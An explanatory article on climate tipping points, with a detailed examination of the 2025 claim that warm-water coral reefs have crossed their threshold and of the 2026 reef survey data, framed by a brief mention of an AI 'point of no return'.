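# Declaring climate tipping points crossed, from coral reefs to ice sheets, and what it implies for declaring an AI point of no return

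## What a climate tipping point is

A climate tipping point is a level of warming, or of some other pressure on the climate, beyond which part of the climate system reorganises into a different state. For example, a rainforest can dry out and turn into savanna, or an ice sheet can begin a retreat that continues even if the warming stops. Oceanographers had a simple model of one such switch, in the ocean's deep circulation, by 1961, and climate scientists have used the term "tipping point" since about 2005. On a few occasions they have said that part of the system had already passed its tipping point or was passing it, as they did for glaciers in West Antarctica in 2014 and warm-water coral reefs in October 2025.

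A statement that a climate tipping point has been crossed is mostly about the future, so nobody can check it by observation alone. People who fear that humanity could lose control of AI systems face the same difficulty when they talk about a point of no return, after which nobody could prevent that loss.

### Four properties under one name

The usual definition comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. Its Sixth Assessment Report describes a tipping point as a critical level past which a system "reorganizes, often abruptly and/or irreversibly". Because of the word "often", a slow and reversible change could still qualify if the definition is read literally. The definition also leaves out the cause of the change, which many researchers consider central. In practice, the term covers four properties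 that do not always occur together.

The threshold is the level of forcing at which a small extra push makes a qualitative difference to the system's future. Forcing is the outside pressure on a system, here usually global warming in degrees above the late nineteenth century. *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues, 2022) takes "small" to mean about 0.2°C, which is within natural variability. Many harmful changes have no such threshold. For example, methane hydrates, deposits of frozen methane under the sea bed, break down at different temperatures in different places, so the total loss grows roughly in proportion to the warming.

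Tipping points also involve self-amplification. Greenland's ice is the standard example. As the surface melts, it sinks to a lower altitude, where the air is warmer, and melts faster. Feedback like this is common and mostly harmless in the long run. Suppose each unit of melting causes a further half unit. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which comes to 2, so the feedback only doubles the effect of the warming. But if each unit causes another full unit or more, the sum keeps growing, and the melting continues even if the warming stops. Armstrong McKay and colleagues call something a tipping point only if it meets this runaway condition, at least for a while.

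Abruptness is harder to define, because people measure it against different things. In the IPCC's *Glossary*, an abrupt change is one much faster than the typical rate in the system's history, but abrupt *climate* change must happen within a few decades. Ice sheets take far longer than that to disappear. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) point out in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* that the loss of an ice sheet is self-amplifying and irreversible but not abrupt on any human timescale.

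Calling a change irreversible means little without specifying a period and a forcing, for example that the system will not recover within a certain number of years at a certain temperature. The IPCC's 2019 report on the oceans and ice made irreversibility a requirement for a tipping point, so a system had to stay changed even when its drivers eased. The Sixth Assessment dropped that requirement because, as Armstrong McKay and colleagues explain, it is hard to prove irreversibility over long periods with current models. They also allow for reversible tipping points as a special case.

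The definition is now under revision. In November 2025 the IPCC and the World Climate Research Programme brought 73 scientists to Paris, partly to clarify the vocabulary. In the proceedings, which the IPCC (2026) published without endorsing them, the participants called the existing definition too vague and said people use it in conflicting ways. They proposed defining a tipping *system* instead of a tipping point. A tipping system would be a component of the Earth that, once it crosses a critical threshold, undergoes self-reinforcing changes that are abrupt, "not reversible on human timescales", or both. Unlike the existing definition, this one includes self-reinforcement. The participants noted that "irreversible" and "human timescales" still need to be defined.

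### A model that tips

The simplest model of tipping fits on one line:

dx/dt = a + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system, a is the forcing, and dx/dt is the speed at which the state changes. Low values of x represent the familiar state, such as an ice sheet in place, and high values represent the state after tipping. Climate researchers use this equation to represent ice sheets, forests and ocean currents. *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model for climate* (2020) ties a to global warming. The forcing is 0 in the pre-industrial climate and grows in proportion to temperature, reaching 0.385 at the warming where the system tips.

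The system is at rest when dx/dt is zero. With a = 0, this happens at x = −1, x = 0 and x = 1. The system returns to −1 or 1 after a small push, but if it is pushed slightly away from 0, it keeps moving in the same direction. So −1 and 1 are stable states, and 0 is the boundary between them.

As a slowly increases, the low state rises and the watershed falls. At a = 0.3 the low state is at −0.79 and the watershed at −0.34. They meet where the slope 1 − 3x² is zero, at x = −1/√3, or −0.577. Putting that into the condition for rest, a = x³ − x, gives a = 2/(3√3), or 0.385. Above this value the low state and the watershed no longer exist, so the system moves to the high state, at about 1.15. Near this value, raising the forcing by a thousandth can change the state by 1.7.

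Returning to the low state is harder. Lowering a to 0.38 has almost no effect, because the high state still exists and the system is already in it. Even when a is back at 0, where it began, the system rests at 1 instead of −1. The high state disappears only at a = −0.385 (by the same algebra with the signs reversed), and the system falls back to the low side only below that value. This gap between the forcing that tips a system and the forcing that lets it return is called hysteresis. As a result, when a is between −0.385 and 0.385, one has to know the system's history as well as the forcing to tell which state it is in.

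The model is too symmetric to take literally. On the scaling above, a system that tips at 1.5°C of warming would recover only in a climate 1.5°C colder than the pre-industrial one. Greenland's gap between tipping and recovery looks smaller. Armstrong McKay and colleagues put its tipping threshold at about 1.5°C of warming, and evidence from past climates and models suggests that ice covers the island fully only below about 0.3 to 0.5°C. On those numbers, an existing ice sheet can persist at 1°C, but a lost one would not grow back to its full size.

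### Slow forcing, chance and speed

In the account so far, the forcing rises slowly until the old state disappears. In *Tipping points in open systems*, Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) distinguished this mechanism from two others, in which tipping is caused by random fluctuations or by how fast the forcing changes. They produced all three in a simple model of the Earth's energy balance.

Random fluctuations can push a system over the watershed while its old state still exists. In the one-line model, this takes a shift in x of 1 when a = 0 but only 0.45 when a = 0.3, and the required shift shrinks to zero as a approaches 0.385. A run of bad years can therefore tip a system that has not reached its threshold. Something like this seems to happen in simulations of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the system of currents that carries warm water northward through the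 Atlantic. Kopp and colleagues note that in at least some global climate models, the circulation collapses in some runs and survives in others, even though greenhouse gases follow the same path in every run.

Speed is the least intuitive of the three. Some systems can adjust to a large change in forcing if it comes slowly but tip if the same change comes fast, even when there are no fluctuations and the old state never vanishes. The one-line model cannot tip this way. While a stays between −0.385 and 0.385, the low state always lies below −0.577 and the watershed always lies above that value, so a system that lags behind a fast change is still on the side where it started. Permafrost may be able to tip this way. Microbes give off heat as they decompose carbon-rich frozen soil, and Armstrong McKay and colleagues describe a possible collapse, the "compost bomb", in which sufficiently rapid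 regional warming sets off heating from within the soil.

A threshold in degrees fully describes a system's tipping point only when the forcing is slow and the fluctuations are small. Published thresholds are given in degrees even though today's forcing is not slow compared with the response of an ice sheet or a forest.

### Passed, committed, visible

Saying that a system "has tipped" may mean that the forcing has passed the threshold, that the change has become committed, or that the change has become visible. In the model, these moments can be far apart in time.

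If the system is in its low state and the forcing jumps from 0.3 to 0.485, the forcing passes the threshold immediately. The system still returns to its low state if the forcing drops back to 0.3 within about 3.6 units of the model's time. After that, x has crossed the boundary between the two states at −0.34, and the system continues to the high state even if the forcing returns to 0.3. When x crosses that boundary, the system has covered less than a quarter of the distance between its old state and its new one, and an observer might reasonably describe it as somewhat disturbed. *Tipping in an adaptive climate network model* (2025) uses the same equation but counts an element as tipped only when x reaches +0.577, which happens later still.

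Committed change is change that will follow even if the forcing stops rising, though little of it is visible yet. If the forcing had stayed at 0.485, the change would have been committed from the first instant. There was a grace period only because the forcing later fell. A claim that change is committed is therefore incomplete without an assumption about what the forcing does next. Armstrong McKay and colleagues, for example, state that the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets might still escape collapse after an overshoot if warming returns below 1.5°C soon enough, probably within decades.

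Some systems take much longer than others to show the change after crossing a threshold. Greenland's ice would take about 10,000 years to disappear on the central estimate, and at least 1,000. West Antarctica's would take about 2,000. The change takes around ten years in a coral reef, and also in the sinking of cold water in the subpolar gyre, a rotating current south of Greenland. In a draft of the Paris proceedings in the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026), the scientists preparing a World Climate Research Programme assessment of tipping points list "substantial latency" between irreversible commitment and the full response as a typical trait of tipping systems. A declaration about an ice sheet therefore has to be a forecast, while one about a reef can come close to reporting something visible.

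### How the term entered climate science

The term "tipping point" came from the study of cities. Morton Grodzins and Thomas Schelling used it for American neighbourhoods that, on their account, "tipped" from mostly white to mostly Black once the non-white share passed a certain level. Malcolm Gladwell's *The Tipping Point* popularised it in 2000. Kopp and colleagues trace its move into climate science to a 2005 lecture by the NASA climatologist James Hansen and a 2007 commentary by Tim Lenton and Hans Joachim Schellnhuber. The lecture and the commentary both had partly political aims. Hansen, speaking at the American Geophysical Union, warned of feedbacks that could suddenly speed up change. Lenton and Schellnhuber wanted policymakers to rule out any climate strategy that clearly failed to avert the risk of reaching a tipping point.

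The peer-reviewed version followed in 2008, when Lenton, Schellnhuber and others published a formal definition and a shortlist of "tipping elements", the parts of the Earth system that might tip because of human activity this century. The nine elements were Arctic summer sea ice, the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Atlantic overturning circulation, El Niño, the Indian summer monsoon, the West African monsoon with the Sahel, the Amazon rainforest and the boreal forest. They acknowledged that few tipping points had been convincingly established, and justified the review by the political demand for temperature targets. The phrase "tipping point" was in use before most of the evidence existed, and critics have objected to this ever since. The literature now includes more than 2,200 papers.

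The ideas behind climate tipping points date back to at least 1990, when IPCC authors wrote about "surprises" and "irreversibility" in their first report, with records of past climates in mind. The Seventh Assessment Report, now in preparation, will be the first to give the subject its own chapter.

### The 2022 review, and what has changed since

In 2022, Armstrong McKay and colleagues reassessed the whole list using the observations, records of past climates and model studies that had accumulated since 2008. For each candidate, they judged whether change would sustain itself, at what level of warming, how fast and with what consequences. They identified sixteen tipping elements. Nine are "core" elements, which affect the working of the whole Earth system, and seven are "regional" ones such as coral reefs and mountain glaciers, where many small tipping points have such similar temperature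 thresholds that they are crossed almost at once.

The review gave each element a threshold estimate, consisting of a range of warming and a central value. It called tipping "possible" above the bottom of the range and "likely" above the central value. Warming then stood at about 1.1°C, and for five elements the bottom of the range lay at or below that: the Greenland ice sheet, the West Antarctic ice sheet, coral reefs, abrupt permafrost thaw and convection in the subpolar gyre. This is why the review found that the world may already have passed five tipping points. All five were cases of exceedance, meaning that the forcing had risen above part of the threshold estimate, but exceedance does not by itself show that anything has tipped. None of the sixteen central values lay below 1.1°C.

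The University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report*, which Lenton leads and to which Armstrong McKay contributes, has since revised several of the numbers. The right-hand column below gives the values from the 2025 edition.

| System | 2022 central estimate (range) | Time for the change, central estimate | 2025 position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C (0.8–3) | 10,000 years | around 1.5°C |
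| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C (1–3) | 2,000 years | around 1.5°C |
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5°C (1–2) | 10 years | 1.2°C |
| Permafrost (abrupt thaw) | 1.5°C (1–2.3) | 200 years | around 1.5°C |
| Subpolar gyre convection | 1.8°C (1.1–3.8) | 10 years | around 1.5°C |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C (2–6), without deforestation | 100 years | at risk below 2°C, with deforestation |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4°C (1.4–8) | 50 years | around 2°C |
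| Boreal forest (southern edge in 2022) | 4°C (1.4–5) | 100 years | around 2°C |

The estimated tipping thresholds for the Atlantic circulation and the boreal forest have each dropped from 4°C to about 2°C, though the report's editors still call the likelihood of the Atlantic circulation tipping uncertain because the models and observations are limited. They also added river deltas and peat bogs to the list. By then, warming had reached about 1.4°C, the bottom of the 2022 ranges for the Atlantic circulation and the boreal forest. Even without the revised thresholds, this raises the number of systems for which warming has reached the bottom of the range from five to seven.

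These estimates change as scientists learn more. The estimated threshold for West Antarctica was 3.5 to 5.5°C in 2008 and 1.5°C by 2022, although the ice had not become proportionally more fragile. A revised estimate can therefore move a system from "below its threshold" to "above its threshold" without any change in the system, as happened when scientists lowered the coral estimate to 1.2°C. Stocker, Belcher and colleagues (2026) report in *Insights from Climate Tipping Point Science for the Forthcoming IPCC Seventh Assessment* that experts do not yet agree on whether a system that tipped in the distant past would tip again under present-day warming, or at what temperatures.

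### A tipping point that came off the list

Arctic summer sea ice topped the 2008 shortlist and, according to Kopp and colleagues, was the first climate tipping point proposed in the scientific literature. The case looked strong because bright ice reflects sunlight and dark water absorbs it, so each loss of ice warms the ocean and melts more ice. The ice has also declined rapidly since the 1970s, and since the 1990s faster than the IPCC projected.

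Arctic summer sea ice is now generally not regarded as a tipping point. The feedback is too weak to cause runaway melting, because open water also loses heat more readily, which damps the melting. In both observations and models, the area of summer ice declines linearly as cumulative emissions rise. Armstrong McKay and colleagues expect ice-free Septembers to occur occasionally above 1.5°C, commonly beyond 2°C and every year at around 3°C. They expect no level of warming at which the loss would continue after the warming stopped, and they reclassified the summer ice as a "threshold-free feedback". They kept the winter ice as a tipping point, with a threshold of about 6.3°C, but a year later the Global Tipping Points (2023) assessment rated both summer and winter ice as unlikely to have a threshold.

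Rapid decline, even faster than forecast, is poor evidence of tipping. Arctic summer sea ice has shrunk dramatically without a tipping point, though its loss is still serious for the Arctic. An ice sheet could also be committed to collapse while looking much as it did before. To tell whether a system has tipped, scientists need to know what it would do if the forcing stopped, which satellite images can't show.

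## The 2025 judgement that coral reefs have passed their threshold

On 13 October 2025, a month before the COP30 climate summit in Brazil, 160 scientists from 23 countries published the second *Global Tipping Points Report*. Lenton, Milkoreit and colleagues write in *Global Tipping Points Report 2025 Summary* (2025) that warm-water coral reefs, which grow in the tropics and subtropics, are crossing their tipping point at 1.4°C of warming. The Stockholm Resilience Centre, a partner institute, announced this as the first climate tipping point reached, in *World reaches first climate tipping point* (2025), although glaciologists had made a similar claim about West Antarctica in 2014.

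Corals can die within weeks or months of a heatwave, yet the 2025 declaration mostly compares a temperature with an estimated threshold. Whether reefs have passed that threshold depends heavily on whose estimate one uses.

### How a reef tips

Reef-building corals feed on what microscopic algae make inside their tissue. When the water stays too warm, the corals expel the algae and turn white, which biologists call bleaching. They can recover if the water cools soon enough, but otherwise they starve. Mass bleaching happens when the sea stays more than 1°C above its usual summer maximum for 8 to 12 weeks, according to *Considerations for determining warm-water coral reef tipping points* (Pearce-Kelly, Altieri and colleagues, 2025).

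The death of many corals amounts to tipping only if it causes further decline. Pearce-Kelly and colleagues describe this happening in the Chagos Archipelago in the central Indian Ocean, where heatwaves in 2015 and 2016 destroyed 90% of the coral cover. Very few adults capable of spawning survived, so the reefs produced fewer larvae, and no new growth appeared for three years. The larvae that did arrive had trouble settling because the dead skeletons were crumbling into rubble and fine sediment. An encrusting sponge left them even less room to grow, spreading over the bare surfaces and covering more than 80% of one reef.

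That is only one archipelago, and the claim about reefs worldwide assumes that many of them tip at nearly the same warming. In support, Armstrong McKay and colleagues point out that bleaching can strike about 1,000 km of the Great Barrier Reef at once. A global threshold therefore summarises many local ones, and someone has to decide what share of reefs must be lost before reefs as a whole count as having tipped. Lenton and colleagues speak of losing functional reefs "at meaningful scale" but give no number in their summary.

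Reef collapse also takes a decade to confirm. Pearce-Kelly and colleagues count a reef as collapsed when it has too little live coral to support its usual range of species, typically less than about 10% cover, and has failed to recover for ten years. By that standard, nobody could confirm before about 2033 that the heat of 2023 to 2025 had collapsed a reef.

### The argument in premises

McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta, who co-wrote the report's coral chapter, explained their reasoning in *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A* (2025), roughly as follows.

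1. The threshold for warm-water reefs lies between 1.0 and 1.5°C of warming, with 1.2°C as the central estimate.
2. Warming has reached about 1.35°C (1.4°C in the report's summary), and the year 2024 on its own was above 1.5°C.
3. Long-term warming will reach 1.5°C within the next decade.
4. Between 2023 and 2025, the worst bleaching event on record exposed more than 80% of the world's reefs to temperatures at which corals bleach.
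5. Therefore reefs are crossing their tipping point.

Warming has passed the central estimate of the reefs' threshold, but the estimated range extends to 1.5°C, so the real threshold could still be above the current 1.4°C. The forecast for the next decade is hard to dispute, but it supports the claim that reefs will cross the threshold, not that they are crossing it now.

The heat of 2024 is ambiguous evidence because the range refers to long-term warming, and a single hot year can exceed 1.5°C before the temperature drops back. But corals die from a few hot weeks whatever the long-term average is, so one extreme year can tip a reef before the average reaches its threshold. This is the tipping by random fluctuation that Ashwin and colleagues described.

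Only the bleaching record is about the reefs themselves, and its 80% figure is weaker than it sounds because it counts reefs exposed to dangerous heat. A reef can go through such heat without bleaching much, and it can bleach without dying. The figure shows that the heat was very widespread, but not how many corals died, which has to come from reef surveys. Lenton and colleagues do write of "unprecedented mortality", but the summary gives no global figure for it.

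According to the chapter, the ocean has not yet fully warmed in response to the greenhouse gases already in the atmosphere. Pearce-Kelly and colleagues estimate that most of the ocean warming caused by a given level of greenhouse gases takes roughly 25 to 50 years to appear. Reefs would therefore face hotter water than today's even if concentrations stayed where they are. The delay makes the outlook worse, but this is again an argument about what will happen.

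### From "are crossing" to a point of no return

The claim was made with varying degrees of certainty. Lenton and colleagues worded it most carefully in the summary's pages on ecosystems, where they wrote that warming has passed the central estimate of the threshold and that "therefore regional tipping is likely underway". The 2022 review used "likely" in the same way. In their key messages, Lenton and colleagues omitted "likely" and wrote that reefs "are crossing their thermal tipping point". The University of Exeter used "are passing" in its press release and added that small refuges may survive.

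Global Tipping Points' *Case Studies*, the report's web page, describes the 1.2°C estimate as "already exceeded", which is a statement about temperature. It also warns that the Paris Agreement's limits of 1.5°C and "well below 2°C" will not prevent reefs from "irreversibly passing" their tipping point, wording that places the irreversible passage in the future.

Lenton was bolder in interviews. He told the news agency AFP, "Sadly, we're now almost certain that we crossed one of those tipping points" (Perry, 2025, *World's coral reefs crossing survival limit*). That puts the crossing in the past and expresses much more confidence than "likely", which the IPCC defines as a probability of at least 66%.

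McField and colleagues were more guarded. They answered yes when asked whether reefs had breached the tipping point, but then explained that reefs are "already reaching a dangerous tipping point" and wrote, "We're not saying everything is now lost. It's a process." In their account, exceeding the threshold means the existing decline accelerates, and whether the loss becomes irreversible depends on how far and for how long warming overshoots. This is much weaker than the usual meaning of a tipping point, which involves change that sustains itself. A decline can be fast without sustaining itself, as with Arctic summer sea ice.

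Most of the press, by contrast, described the change as irreversible or nearly so. Perry's own opening sentence describes reefs as almost certainly past "a point of no return", and the same phrase appears in the headline of Science Media Centre Spain's *Warm-water coral reefs pass their point of no return* (2025). The technology site 404 Media, in *Earth's Climate Has Passed Its First Irreversible Tipping Point*, dropped the IPCC's "often" and wrote "irreversible". Withers (2025) wrote "almost irreversible" in *Climate Tipping Points Are Being Crossed, Scientists Warn Ahead Of COP30*, for Reuters. ScienceAlert's *Mass Coral Die-Offs Confirm First Breach of a Major Climate Tipping Point* used the strongest wording, opening with "It's official" and stating that the planet's temperatures can no longer sustain warm-water reefs.

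The drama in the news coverage came from the report's lead authors. Lenton told reporters that "we can no longer talk about tipping points as a future risk", and Scientific American's *Coral Die-Off Marks Earth's First Climate 'Tipping Point,' Scientists Say* quotes the same sentence from another lead author, Steve Smith. The people who wrote the coral chapter believe it is not too late to save the reefs, though a reader who saw only the headlines would conclude that it is. They want warming brought back below 1.2°C with as little overshoot as possible, and eventually to 1°C.

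### Why 2025 and not 2023

The first edition of the report, published in 2023, gave the same estimate of 1.2°C, within a range of 1.0 to 1.5°C. Warming had passed 1.2°C by then, but that edition did not declare any tipping point reached, as Scientific American noted.

McField and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They explain that in 2023 they were not sure the world would come so near to 1.5°C so soon. Then 2024 gave them "a taste of what a 1.5C world would be", and the bleaching event that had begun in 2023 became the longest and most severe on record. They also write that there was less awareness in 2023 of how badly warming would overshoot 1.5°C without much stronger climate policy. They now say they are "far more certain" that the future of reefs is under profound threat.

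According to this answer, the temperature, the forecast and the visible damage had changed, but the threshold had not. The answer also suggests that passing the central estimate of 1.2°C was not enough for a declaration, which would otherwise have come in 2023. The declaration came only when warming was close to 1.5°C, the top of the range, where little room remains for the threshold to be higher. Waiting until then is a sensible rule, and stricter than the summary's step from "central estimate crossed" to "likely underway". It also means that the declaration depends more on the upper bound than on the much-quoted central estimate.

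### Where the 1.2°C comes from

The paper by Pearce-Kelly and colleagues is the chapter authors' fullest published discussion of where the coral threshold lies. Its authors include McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta, who signed the question-and-answer sheet. The paper reviews how heat, acidification, disease, storms, overfishing and other pressures harm reefs and make one another worse. It does not calculate a threshold, but in the abstract the authors "endorse" the 1.2°C figure from the 2023 *Global Tipping Points Report*.

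The 2023 report adopted 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide as a second coral threshold beside the 1.2°C. This draws on work by Veron and others, cited by Pearce-Kelly and colleagues, who argued in 2009 that reefs can survive in the long term only if carbon dioxide falls well below that level. The two thresholds are not equivalent, because Pearce-Kelly and colleagues think that 350 parts per million would probably still be too much to hold warming to 1.2°C. The thresholds also give very different dates. Carbon dioxide passed 350 parts per million in the late 1980s and is now above 420, so by that measure reefs have been past their threshold for more than three decades.

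A more direct source for 1.2°C is a passage that Pearce-Kelly and colleagues quote from the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming. It projected with high confidence that reefs would be at very high risk at 1.2°C, and that at this temperature or higher "coral-dominated ecosystems will be non-existent". Warming has since passed 1.2°C, and reefs dominated by coral still exist, though they are fewer and in worse condition. Taken literally, the projection was too pessimistic, or at least too early.

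The journal, *Earth System Dynamics*, publishes its referees' exchanges with authors, and the referees criticised this weakness. The first version, *Assessment of warm-water coral reef tipping point thresholds* (2024), gave the same 1.2°C threshold but a range of 0.7 to 1.5°C. One anonymous referee thought that a paper without original data belonged in a general introductory book. Another called it an "uncritical, out of date, and selective citation review" and asked for a systematic review of the literature, confidence intervals, and the reasons for lowering the threshold from 1.5°C. *Author response to reviewer comments* says that the paper used published values and did not create new ones, and it refers to the conclusions of the 2023 report for the reasoning behind 1.2°C.

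The question came up again in the second round. In his *Referee Report* (2024), the coral scientist Lyndon DeVantier praised the manuscript and asked for more on the rationale for both 1.2°C and 350 parts per million. Pearce-Kelly and colleagues addressed his other general requests, such as more case studies, but not this one, though DeVantier later wrote that they had dealt with his points adequately. A new anonymous referee objected that, without a systematic review, the threshold in the abstract was not robust. Pearce-Kelly and colleagues answered that they were calling for robust assessments and wrote, "we are not claiming this is a robust assessment." The editor, Gabriele Messori, considered this acceptable in a perspective piece, which presents an informed opinion. The journal recorded three decisions of "major revisions" before accepting the paper in November 2024.

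The review process also changed how the paper described current conditions. Messori passed on a comment from a scientist who had declined to review the paper and had read only the abstract. This scientist complained that temperature and carbon dioxide were already above the proposed thresholds and said the authors had to admit it, but conceded that nobody can be sure a tipping point has been passed until several years later. In the final round, recorded in the *Response to Reviewers* by Pearce-Kelly and colleagues (2024), Messori recommended a brief comment on "possible tipping points already having been crossed". The abstract that appeared in February 2025, eight months before the announcement that made headlines, omits "possible" and states that the thresholds "have already been exceeded" and that reefs are in overshoot.

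The 1.2°C figure comes from the 2023 report. The 2025 paper endorsed it without deriving it again, so the paper is not independent confirmation, and the 2025 report then used the figure to declare that reefs had passed their threshold. The figure isn't necessarily wrong. Plenty of evidence shows reefs in trouble at this level of warming, and a fuller account of how the stresses interact would probably lower the threshold, according to the 2025 paper.

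The authors also recommend the precautionary principle, by which they mean preferring the lower values in a range when knowledge is lacking. This is good advice for setting a limit, since too much caution does little harm compared with losing the reefs. But a lower threshold also allows an earlier declaration that the world has passed it, so a figure chosen for safety can make an unproven crossing look established.

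### What the upper bound does

The 2022 review gave high confidence to its higher coral estimate of 1.5°C, with a range of 1.0 to 2.0°C. Some scientists worked on both the review and the 2025 report, and the two estimates rely on much the same projections. The review cited an IPCC projection that 70 to 90% of reefs would be gone at 1.5°C and nearly all by 2°C. Pearce-Kelly and colleagues cite it too, along with finer-scale models that project losses of 95 to 99% at 1.5°C. That warming looks like the middle of the transition if it destroys 70 to 90% of reefs, and like the end if it destroys 99%. The newer models support the lower range, but part of the difference between the estimates comes from not having settled how many reefs must be lost before the threshold counts as crossed.

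Neither the review nor the report's summary gives a probability curve for the threshold, so the following calculation assumes one, only as an illustration. The assumed probability density is a triangle that rises from zero at the bottom of the range to a peak at the central estimate, then falls to zero at the top. The chance that warming has passed the threshold is the share of the triangle's area below the current temperature.

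That share is (T − a)² / ((b − a)(c − a)) for a temperature T below the peak, and 1 − (b − T)² / ((b − a)(b − c)) above it, where a is the bottom of the range, c is the peak and b is the top. At 1.4°C, the share is 1 − 0.1² / (0.5 × 0.3), or 93%, for the 2025 range and 0.4² / (1.0 × 0.5), or 32%, for the 2022 range.

| Assumed threshold range | Passed at 1.2°C | Passed at 1.4°C | Passed at 1.5°C |
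|---|---|---|---|
| 2025: 1.0–1.5°C, peak 1.2°C | 40% | 93% | 100% |
| 2022: 1.0–2.0°C, peak 1.5°C | 8% | 32% | 50% |
| Mixed: 1.0–2.0°C, peak 1.2°C | 20% | 55% | 69% |

The 2025 range gives a 93% chance that reefs have passed their threshold, so Lenton's "almost certain" is a fair description. That range is also consistent with the authors not declaring the threshold crossed in 2023, when warming was not far above 1.2°C and the chance was nearer to even. On the 2022 range, reefs have more likely than not yet to pass their threshold. The mixed row keeps the lower central estimate and changes only the top of the range, but this alone reduces the chance from 93% to little better than even.

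The upper bound matters even more for the report's most precise claim. Lenton and colleagues write that reefs are "virtually certain (>99% probability) to tip" if warming stabilises at 1.5°C, and their stated reason is that the range ends there. Any curve that ends at 1.5°C gives 100% at that temperature. If the upper end of the triangle moves to 1.6°C, the figure falls to 96%, and at 2.0°C it is 69%. The 99% therefore expresses how sure Lenton and colleagues are that the threshold cannot be higher than 1.5°C. It should not be confused with the 99% that Pearce-Kelly and colleagues cite from one of the fine-scale models, which is a share of reefs lost.

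The triangle is crude, and it treats the world's reefs as if they shared one threshold. A range without hard limits would make all these figures less extreme and move the 2025 estimate further from 100%.

### Reactions on publication

Outside scientists largely agreed that reefs are in serious decline. They differed over what the report implied about their future.

Michael Studivan, a coral ecologist at the University of Miami, accepted the declaration outright, saying "We are there" in the news story that Scientific American reprinted. Studivan's reason was that reefs no longer get the quiet years between disturbances when they used to recover. This is a stronger argument than the comparison of temperatures because it concerns the reefs' own ability to recover. Pearce-Kelly and colleagues similarly argue that corals do not have time to recover when mass die-offs come more than twice a decade.

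The sharpest disagreement came in comments to the Guardian, reported in *Planet's first catastrophic climate tipping point reached, report says* (Readfearn, 2025). Peter Mumby of the University of Queensland accepted the decline but pointed to emerging evidence that corals can adapt, and thought that some reefs could remain viable even at 2°C. His objection is mainly to the upper bound in the calculation above. The report also predicts that some refuges will survive, so the remaining disagreement is over how much reef would be left at 2°C. The phrases "some reefs" and "meaningful scale" are too vague to settle it.

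The Australian Institute of Marine Science, which monitors the Great Barrier Reef, told Readfearn that global figures need careful interpretation because they hide large regional differences. It added that temperatures have not yet stabilised, which leaves "a narrow window of opportunity to act". McField and colleagues would probably not object to that. Tracy Ainsworth, vice-president of the International Coral Reef Society, described ecosystems that are reorganising, in many places with less coral or less diversity. Her description is close to the IPCC's definition of a tipping point, in which a system "reorganizes" and need not disappear.

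Pep Canadell, who directs the Global Carbon Project, preferred to set aside "the controversy over what is and is not a tipping point". He told Science Media Centre Spain that many large ecosystems, including reefs, now show clear signs of collapse, which is reason enough to cut emissions quickly. Canadell is probably right that the label changes little for emissions policy, but it may matter more for the reefs. Mumby feared that society would "give up on coral reefs" if people came to believe that nobody could save them. Mike Barrett of WWF-UK, a co-author of the report, instead called reef conservation more critical than ever, above all in the refuges that could later reseed other reefs. The chapter's question-and-answer sheet includes the question "Should conservation action stop?" The answer given is that reefs urgently need more conservation funding to curb overfishing, pollution and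 coastal building while the water is still warming.

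## What reef surveys and models show

The 2025 declaration mostly compared a temperature with an estimated threshold, and surveys of the reefs themselves are an obvious way to check it. In August 2026 the Global Coral Reef Monitoring Network (GCRMN), which pools surveys from more than 120 countries and territories, published the largest assessment of living coral so far. According to GCRMN's *Status of Coral Reefs of the World* (2026), reefs have lost about a tenth of their coral since 1980–2009, but they "have not crossed a point of no return". The data stop in 2024, months before the worst bleaching event on record ended.

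### From hot water to dead coral

Water only one or two degrees too warm can make corals' algae produce toxic chemicals, and the corals expel the algae to protect themselves, the ecologist Molly Asbury explains in National Geographic's *See How Much Corals Have Declined in Just 40 Years* (2026). After this bleaching, "recovery" can mean that the coral survives, or that a reef regrows after many of its corals have died. Regrowth is much slower. Many corals need at least five years to mature and reproduce, and the largest on a reef can be decades old, according to Scimex's *Coral recovery time cut short by warming oceans* (2026), a news release with expert comments.

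Scientists use degree heating weeks to measure how much heat a reef has endured. They usually take the historical average temperature of the reef's warmest month as a stress threshold, then multiply the excess above it by the number of weeks it lasts. Noam Vogt-Vincent of Oxford University, in *Global coral reef collapse is not inevitable*, gives the example of a reef whose warmest month was historically 28°C. Four weeks at 29°C come to (29 − 28) × 4, or 4 degree heating weeks, while either four weeks at 30°C or eight weeks at 29°C would come to 8. Significant bleaching tends to start at about 4, and at 8 or more a reef risks widespread bleaching and death, as the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth explains in its article on the GCRMN report.

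The "more than 80%" of reefs cited in the 2025 argument refers to the 84% that experienced bleaching-level heat stress between early 2023 and mid-2025, according to GCRMN's *The most intense global coral bleaching event on record has likely ended* (2026). Fewer reefs reached the more dangerous level of 8 degree heating weeks, 42.6% in 2024 and 27.4% in 2025.

These figures measure heat, so coral deaths have to be measured by surveys. In the US Virgin Islands, surveyors found that about 53% of corals across 33 reefs bleached and that coral cover fell by 47%. In Belize, more than 90% of the *Acropora*, a group of fast-growing branching corals, died. But the worldwide loss between 2023 and 2024 was 8.9%, roughly a tenth of the 84% loss a reader might infer from the heat figures.

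### The 2026 count

The Global Coral Reef Monitoring Network (GCRMN) used 87,299 surveys at 36,886 reef sites between 1980 and 2024. Its main measure is hard coral cover, the share of the reef surface under living, reef-building coral. Because divers survey some seas much more often than others, the network estimated each region's cover with a statistical model and weighted the regions by their reef area.

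Hard coral cover averaged 30.2% in the reference period, 1980–2009, and 27.3% in 2020–2024, a relative decline of 9.5% (95% credible interval 4.0 to 14.5%). Cover fell steeply at the end of the later period, to 25.8% in 2024, about 15% below the reference level.

Most of the loss came in steps that coincide with the four global bleaching events. GCRMN's *Marine heatwaves are closing the window for coral reef recovery* (2026) gives these relative losses:

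| Event | Loss of hard coral cover |
|---|---|
| 1998–1999 | 6.5% |
| 2010–2011 | 9.9% |
| 2016–2017 | 6.6% |
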